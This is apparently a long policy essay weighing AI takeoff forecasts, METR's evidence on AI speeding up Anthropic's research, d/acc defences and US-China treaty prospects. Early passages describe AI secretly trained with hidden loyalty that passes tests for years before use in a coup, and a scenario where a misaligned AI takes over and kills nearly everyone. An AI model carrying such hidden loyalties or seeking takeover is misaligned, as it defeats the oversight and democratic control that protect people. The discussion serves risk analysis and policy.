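Would-be dictators have usually needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, citizens blocked their way, and legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens and the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

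In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and his colleagues explain how advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to them. A president would no longer have to persuade a general, who has to persuade officers, who have to persuade soldiers. Robots could guard parliament, and software could issue arrest warrants and freeze the opposition's bank accounts. Davidson and his colleagues think a very small group, or even one person, could carry out such a coup in an established democracy.

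If engineers secretly trained a military AI to obey their chief executive, it could follow lawful orders and pass its tests for years before the executive used it in a coup. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it to plan the coup or to hack the systems of anyone who might resist.

Plan A would make some of this harder. A defence ministry with ten suppliers could avoid relying on one company's AI, and published research would help expose hidden loyalties. Legislatures would have years to decide which jobs in the army and police must stay with humans, whereas in a one-year takeoff they might have barely started.

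But a coup requires only AI that can do the work of soldiers and clerks, not superintelligence, and Plan A would allow AI as good as top human experts by 2035. A leader who wanted to stay in power could then combine machines that obey them with the treaty's monitoring equipment. Plan A probably lowers the risk that the winner of a race suddenly seizes power, and raises the risk that an existing government slowly abuses its position. A sudden seizure looks worse because citizens would have less time to resist it, but this holds only if a race would produce a winner able to seize power.

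The scenario's final safeguard is the AI that would refuse to launch nuclear weapons during a coup. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns against relying on this. It accepts that companies should train such guardrails into AI, but says a model's personality can never substitute for the democratic process. It attributes the success of the United States to checks and balances, and doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future.

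Mowshowitz observes that people who equate compute controls with dictatorship mostly don't expect superintelligence soon. One exception is a commenter on the exchange with Krier, who expects superintelligence and says this belief is central to some of their concerns about Plan A. The exceptions have a good argument. The more work AI does, the more power a government gains from controlling the data centres, so people who take AI seriously have more reason to care who controls them.

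### Spreading defences instead

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin would rather make everyone harder to dominate. He begins with an inconsistency in the AI 2027 scenario. The leading AI gains almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029 in the same scenario. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

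In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune responses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give a factor of 18. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the three measures would bring that number to about 1 or less, where an outbreak stops growing. This result depends on each measure working as well in combination as it does alone, and on nearly everyone adopting all three.

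He is similarly hopeful about computer security. If only attackers have a superhuman tool for finding bugs, they will break into many systems. But once programmers have it too, they can find the bugs before releasing the software. He also proposes personal AI that runs on people's own devices and warns them when someone is manipulating them. He sees a modest beginning in a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and dangerous links.

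These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing. But Buterin's argument depends on the leading AI being unable to disable everyone's defences at once, control the local authorities that run them, or convince people that the defences are unnecessary. He admits that many of the measures look unrealistic on a short timeline, but replies that *AI 2027* already assumes technology that would make them practical.

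Buterin calls the broader programme d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. In his comments on AI 2040, he says it includes cryptography, secure hardware, biological defence and secure food supplies, which he thinks are worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives. It overlaps with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also avoids much of the objection to Plan A, since a school can install air filters without giving the government any information about its pupils. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because the second approach requires someone to watch everybody.

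Mowshowitz supports these measures but thinks they won't be enough against superintelligence, and says Buterin knows this. Buterin imagines people protected by an AI slightly less capable than the one attacking them, but in a runaway like the earlier example with r = 2, the defender's AI would soon be far behind, and workers would still have to install the filters. Buterin acknowledges that filters wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks people could defend against those in other ways.

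The defences therefore work best if no one gets far ahead, and Buterin supports slowing down as well as spreading the technology. He says superintelligence in ten years would be less risky than in three, and in thirty years less risky still. He thinks the least intrusive and most robust method is some kind of treaty on the most advanced hardware. The secure hardware he wants for defence would, he thinks, also help inspectors verify compliance. But he regards military and related organisations as the main source of danger and insists that they not be exempt. Inspectors would then have to enter military data centres, the ones governments least want a rival to see.

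## The evidence on how fast AI improves and how much it changes

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin says he remains open-minded about slowing AI down because he has "no idea" whether superintelligence is coming soon or AI will remain a normal technology. He would lean towards Plan A in the first case and join its critics in the second. Test scores and company records give some idea of how fast AI is improving, while figures on revenue, jobs and output show how much it has changed the economy so far. These two kinds of evidence don't match very well.

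### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. The models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and they fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time.

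In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several 2026 estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

METR says "at least" because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizons therefore can't show whether progress has sped up since the spring.

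The Epoch Capabilities Index is further from its upper limit. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the research organisation Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into this score. The best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, so this rate is again equivalent to a doubling about every four months.

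Epoch thinks the current trend began in early 2024, and its scores for public models show no clear break since then. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could do a year's work on its own about half the time. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. The table also uses two shorter horizons as starting points, both for 80 percent success: about three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, and about 15 minutes for OpenAI's agents on the company's real research tasks.

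| Starting point | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 7 months | One every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50 percent success, March 2026 | 7 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 | spring 2033 |
| 3 hours, 80 percent success, March 2026 | 9.4 | spring 2029 | summer 2031 | mid-2035 |
| 15 minutes, 80 percent success on real research, July 2026 | 13 | late 2030 | early 2034 | mid-2039 |

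The dates differ by up to eleven years, even with steady exponential growth in every row. Someone who accepts the last row and a slow doubling time would expect AI to reach this level in about 2039 without any treaty.

The 15-minute figure comes from OpenAI data reported in Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Their results in July were about the same as their average since January. Naam calculates that GPT-6 Astra's index score implies an 80 percent horizon of around 11 hours on tasks like METR's, 44 times the 15-minute figure.

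He concedes that he is comparing different kinds of work. The flat result could also hide some improvement, since researchers probably give harder tasks to better agents. An 80 percent standard also leaves out the long tasks that agents only sometimes finish. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had required human help, so agents completed some of them alone.

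A research project is also harder to check than a test. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. If nobody can recognise a bad step, the project succeeds only 11 percent of the time. If software catches every mistake, the agent can retry failed steps and needs only 1.25 attempts per step on average. With a 50 percent success rate per step, an unchecked project almost never succeeds, while a checked one needs an average of two attempts per step. AI can therefore do very well in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but still need supervision in research, where a flawed experiment can look like a discovery.

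AI models can struggle to make improvements even when the results are easy to check. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where the training time shows whether an idea works. According to The Decoder, contestants had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The AI models contributed little, though they could spend up to $10,000 on computing. They started from code that people had already optimised heavily, so the remaining improvements were probably hard to find.

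### What METR found inside Anthropic

AI companies know much more about their own progress than they publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. It also compares Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research, compared with less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and Naam points out that the same chart shows no research tasks that Claude completed autonomously.

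OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research and doesn't measure the output.

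The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic let METR interview its staff and see internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

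The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to stop it. Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

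The public scores look steadier partly because they leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included.

Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They probably overestimated, but even if they were right, overall progress could have sped up much less. If AI made slightly more than half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

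The report's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that publishing the redacted evidence could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. The report also covers only one company.

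Even so, the result surprised people who had no reason to want it. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that after the report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all moved their dates for AI that can take over AI research to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. These forecasts replace the August dates given earlier. Mowshowitz puts the chance that such AI arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

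Cotra, who didn't work on the report or see the redacted parts, compares it with Anthropic's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

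Progress at twice the old rate doesn't have to compound, though, because AI assistants could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models compounding with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Like r in the earlier formula, it has to exceed 1 for improvements to compound. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, so we can't tell from METR's measurement of the pace which case applies at Anthropic.

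### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate this directly. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR. He and his co-authors ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more researchers or chips. In their model it would if

a × b × c > 1

where a is the return to research, b is how much more research effort comes from more capable AI, and c is how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another.

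They take a to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at about 6.5 from the relation between compute and scores on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, b must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on these estimates the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than that.

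To see how close that is, they start from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. The index then rose 16 points by Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff came to report a fourfold gain. That works out at 9 percent a point, below the threshold, and the paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers more generally found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same sum for those figures gives a wider gap:

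| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9 percent | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4 percent | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2 percent | 7 times |

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Much of his disagreement with a more worried reader could therefore depend on how much each trusts what Anthropic's engineers say about their own productivity.

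The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs have been growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit has produced less progress, and the threshold is higher.

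METR's November figures don't resolve this. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the new model is 8 index points better, that is a gain of 9 percent per point, the same as before. If it is 4 points better, the gain is 17 percent per point, which would pass the threshold if the self-reports are accurate. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

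A loop that passes the threshold can also stall later. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls by slightly less than half, and further progress depends almost entirely on the other process. Some algorithms may also work well only on larger computers, so even a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

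The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that runaway AI progress is close. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith's summary of the debate in November 2026, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because a company that spends enough can make faster progress while getting less for each dollar.

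### Would better AI researchers be better at everything?

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow ones. They think AI is more likely to advance rapidly in software and mathematics soon than in everything at once.

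Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in the posts Smith summarises that AI research is a lot like mathematics. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to reportedly solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. It did so by tirelessly trying a huge number of promising ideas, and Patel expects the same approach to work in AI research.

He may be right about the research but wrong about what it will produce. Tom Reed argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that most problems come from slow, expensive work in the real world. An AI in a sealed data centre can improve its code, but it won't find out why a hospital keeps losing its patients' records. Reed admits that it would be good news if this argument were right.

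Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI skilled only at AI research might get around this obstacle by discovering a method that lets models learn from very few examples while they work. Models would then need much less experience in each hospital, and the narrow advance would quickly become a broad one. The takeoff in AI 2040 depends on a discovery of this kind. Reed's argument makes it less likely that superintelligence emerges from a year of research without much diffusion, but it doesn't include an estimate of the delay.

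### High scores in a fairly ordinary world

Ngo imagines showing people 10 or 20 years ago the test scores of today's AI and asking them to describe the world around it. He thinks they would have predicted AIs with enormous political power, far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or the collapse of office work. None of this has happened. He argues that anyone who expects vertical growth in AI's power should explain why their predictions for the next decade won't fall short in the same way.

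He suggests three possible reasons for the gap. One is that AI may depend more on memorisation than people do, so it looks most capable on tasks that resemble its training. This fits the contrast between OpenAI's research tasks and the benchmarks, but it fits new mathematical proofs rather badly.

Deployment may also have weak links, steps that hold up the whole process however fast the others go. In software, for example, code written faster still needs reviewers and users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

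Ngo's favourite explanation is that many capable minds can work hard and still achieve little together. He says psychology has had clever, well-trained researchers for decades, yet many of their findings failed to replicate. Whole societies have gone centuries with little technical progress. Cooperation may be something that evolution made easy for people but that is hard for machines. If so, a million copies of an AI researcher might produce a million papers but little understanding. In a later post, Naam makes the related argument that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

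This explanation is interesting but hard to test, and it works less well for AI research than for psychology, because an AI company can train a model and see whether the score went up, while a psychologist may wait years to learn that a result was false. METR found real acceleration at Anthropic, so at least some of the contributions there are adding to overall progress.

Kokotajlo, who has published forecasts since 2021, disputes that there is much of a gap. He says AI companies' revenue has grown faster, and AI has added more to GDP, than *AI 2027* predicted. He admits that he overestimated some effects, especially AI-powered persuasion. A commenter in the same discussion argues that Ngo chose the wrong scores. The commenter thinks that if people in the past had heard that AI in 2026 could do three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, they would have predicted roughly the $100 billion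 of coding revenue that companies now earn, and that people were wrong mainly about exams and competition problems, which fairly narrow systems turned out to be able to solve.

Another reader replied that these systems would not have seemed narrow at all 20 years ago. The reader said they can do almost every language and image test from the last decade but are still nowhere near taking over the world, and asked why the next decade should be different. A third commenter thinks AI has done little harm because it has turned out better aligned than expected. That is possible, but it would not explain the absence of breakthroughs.

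### Revenue, adoption and jobs

AI companies' revenue is the best economic evidence for the scenario. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Together that is just over 0.1 percent of world output. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If these two companies kept that up, in three years their revenue would equal about 3 percent of today's world output. Todd warns that the recent acceleration came mainly from Anthropic, whose growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

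AI's customers have changed less. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over three years.

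Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. AI seems to be changing hiring before it changes total employment, as earlier technologies have done without anything like a takeoff.

None of this contradicts a fast takeoff inside one company, but it is awkward for AI 2040's predictions about the wider economy.

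### Growth of 50 percent in a year

An economy growing 50 percent a year doubles in about 21 months, while one growing 2 percent a year takes 35 years. The executives in that survey expect AI to raise their output by 0.8 percent in total over the next three years. They could easily be wrong, as most people were about the internet, but AI 2040 can be right only if their estimate is too low by an enormous factor.

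In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who normally writes in favour of faster growth, finds the economic argument weak even for someone who accepts the technological one. He suggests that one plainly absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario, just as a jury may disregard a witness who has lied about one thing. Krier's argument about the last 5 percent of a process also applies more strongly to the economy than to AI research. A construction firm has to wait for permits, concrete and neighbours, however good its AI model is.

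I would not expect a scenario to collapse in that way, since its parts don't all depend on one another.

AI research could still accelerate sharply inside a few companies even if the growth forecast is far too high. Mowshowitz thinks the forecast is too optimistic and calls the slow spread of AI the best criticism of the scenario, but he doesn't think it changes the recommendations. He is mostly right, though the deal relies partly on the boom to keep people content with it, so slower growth would make it harder to maintain.

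Timothy B. Lee doubts that even superintelligence would have the power the scenario gives it. He says the two sides find each other's intuitions so baffling that they can hardly discuss the question. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who installs AI systems for a living, accepts the scenario's dates for AI's abilities but says that liability, purchasing rules, office politics and unwritten knowledge are obstacles to putting those abilities to use. More capable models have so far needed more people to install them. Even on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects with most of these obstacles removed, AI completes only 16 percent of the projects.

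Mowshowitz answers that with sufficiently advanced AI, these obstacles won't matter for long. The reader asks how long that would be, and observes that new firms usually take decades to displace old ones. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly remake every industry. It is a weaker reason to doubt a misaligned takeover or a coup, because an AI or a dictator could gain control of a country without first reforming industries such as health care.

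### What other forecasters expect

People who forecast "AGI" often mean quite different things, so their dates are hard to compare without the definitions.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, weakly general AI | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test, a school maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, first general AI | One system that passes a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, assembles a model car and does well on exams and coding | October 2032 |
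| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |

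Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The experts on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists.

The two AI Impacts answers come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The researchers evidently gave very different answers depending on the wording, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

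The institute's panel presents a more serious challenge to AI 2040. Its median is about twenty years later than the scenario's default, even though its milestone, beating nine professionals in ten, is easier than superintelligence, which requires beating the best experts. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Anthropic's pace has since roughly doubled on a related measure, with three years left.

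### An estimate of 0.4 percent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders broke the arrival of transformative AI into ten steps. Their AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

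The first three factors cover inventing the necessary algorithms, finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, and running it for less than $25 an hour. The next two cover building cheap, capable robots and massively expanding the supply of chips and power. The last five cover avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

AI has advanced a long way on the first step. It hasn't completed the second, since models need far more data than people and don't reliably learn on the job. Progress on the third has been uneven. AI does many programming tasks for much less than $25 an hour, but in METR's training contest, models with thousands of dollars to spend found little that people hadn't already found.

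If all three early steps were certain, the estimate would rise from 0.4 percent to about 10 percent. Robots and factories would account for most of the remaining doubt. A critic of AI 2040 can therefore accept everything METR found and still doubt that AI will do nearly all physical work by 2043. But superintelligence as AI 2040 describes it could arrive without robots. A war or a depression would also have less time to interrupt a takeoff in 2030 than one in 2043, so the later factors in the estimate should be higher for the earlier date.

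### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its earlier scenario several times. Early in 2026 it found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace during 2025, while most of the events in the scenario were on schedule. A later comparison produced the estimate of 70 to 90 percent mentioned earlier. After METR's November report, the project judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

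The evidence from OpenAI seems less favorable to the scenario than the last result. Naam notes that *AI 2027* forecast an 80 percent horizon of about 11 hours for July 2026. OpenAI's agents reached only 15 minutes on real research tasks that month, although the forecast was for coding tasks like METR's. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and underestimated revenue. It may also have slightly underestimated the speedup of research.

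This is a strong record for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but it covers the period before takeoff, when a forecaster can do well by extending existing trends. Critics such as Naam also expected rapid progress in those years. They disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens once AI does most of the research. *AI 2027* predicts superintelligence by the end of 2027, which is about a year away.

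## The evidence on whether rivals can agree to limits and keep them

If AI is starting to speed up its own development, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, courts and insurers may have too little time to adjust, and agreements between governments matter more. Plan A needs the United States and China to strike a deal in 2029 and keep it for eleven years. Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 percent. Bryce Nyeggen, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it "pure fantasy" and thinks it glosses over how the two countries see each other.

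### Would China accept second place?

A critic named Yishan argues that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another, Prakash, adds that Washington will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the two governments could not agree on any terms. Mowshowitz takes this seriously and thinks even a wise and cooperative American government couldn't grant equality without getting a lot in return.

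Plan A would hold China and the United States to the same limit on AI capability, but China would still have only a bit more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. China's leaders could see this as a large gain on their country's present 12 percent of the world's compute, or as a formal admission of inferiority.

Rivals have signed unequal deals before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons of battleships, while the United States and Britain kept 525,000 tons each. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the American delegates knew Japan would settle for 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japan won a promise from the other two to build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years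 later. An unequal deal can last more than a decade, but the inequality gives the weaker side a reason to leave once it feels stronger.

Whether any terms would suit both sides also depends on how dangerous their leaders think a race is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100, the winner of a race gets all of it, everyone gets nothing if control of AI is lost, and a deal carries no risk. Suppose also that American leaders put their chance of winning at 80 percent and Chinese leaders put theirs at 40 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, but rivals are often both optimistic. Each side accepts a deal only if its share is worth at least what it expects from racing.

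| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left over to bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 40 | −20 |
| 5 percent | 76 | 38 | −14 |
| 17 percent | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Leaders who think the race is safe demand more in total than there is to share, but they can agree once both put the risk above about 17 percent. Lifland, who thinks a race would end in a misaligned takeover three times out of four, sees many deals that both sides could accept, while a president who thinks the risk is 5 percent sees none. This is roughly Mowshowitz's point that advanced AI creates large gains from trade, and that people often find a way to trade when the gains are large.

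The optimism in the example is realistic. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Americans disagree about what China wants. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that a verified deal might be possible. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" and has no interest in coexistence. Even if Chhabra is right, a deal could still be possible, since the United States signed arms treaties with a Soviet Union that hoped to outlast it.

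Voters may resist Plan A. Corbitt doubts that Canadians would accept Chinese data centres, and many Americans don't want even American ones. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they oppose unchecked growth in data centres. New York's governor has imposed a moratorium on building them, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. These voters might welcome a slowdown but are unlikely to welcome Plan A's hundredfold growth in chips by 2033.

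A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expects politicians to prefer a blunter policy. If candidates in 2028 compete to sound tough on AI, the commenter says, the simplest promise is to take over the companies. The commenter also doubts that a government frightened enough to sign a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands. AI 2040 doesn't explore a government takeover, though the American government has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol.

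### What a crisis can and can't change

Mowshowitz's general reply is that politics looks hopeless until the reasons become compelling, and that peace treaties often contain concessions that seemed impossible until the signing.

The Cold War only partly supports his view. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The test ban didn't need inspectors, because each side could detect most of the banned explosions from a distance. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, and American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, nearly 26 years after the crisis. In AI 2040, inspectors go into data centres within a year of the deal.

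A crisis can also destroy a deal. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering an arms treaty he had signed six months earlier. An AI accident that frightened the American and Chinese governments equally might help them reach an agreement. But if an AI agent built in China shut down American hospitals, the United States might take it for an attack, which would make a treaty less likely.

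### Five agreements and how they fared

| Agreement | Limits | Checks | How long the limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | The full 15 years, 1994–2009 |
| New START | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers for each side | The same, with up to 18 inspections a year | 9 years with inspections, then 3 without before Russia suspended it; expired in February 2026 |
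| Iran nuclear deal | Uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent, and a small stockpile | UN inspectors, cameras, electronic seals | About 3½ years, 2016–2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | No inspections | In force since 1975; the Soviet Union violated it from the start |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports, trade bans, measurements of the air | In force since 1989, with one large known breach |

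START is the most encouraging precedent for Plan A. AI chips, like missiles, are expensive, come from a few factories and sit in places that satellites can see. START also included a small version of research transparency, because it largely forbade the two countries to encrypt the signals their missiles sent during test flights, so each could study the other's tests.

Missing a hidden AI project could be more dangerous than missing a few warheads because, unlike a missile, the AI might improve itself until it was far ahead. When each side has 1,550 warheads, an extra 50 change very little, so inspectors could miss some without much harm.

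The New START nuclear treaty failed because the United States and Russia were in conflict over a separate issue, the war in Ukraine. Covid interrupted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly cause an AI deal between the United States and China to fail. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese scholar says that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries.

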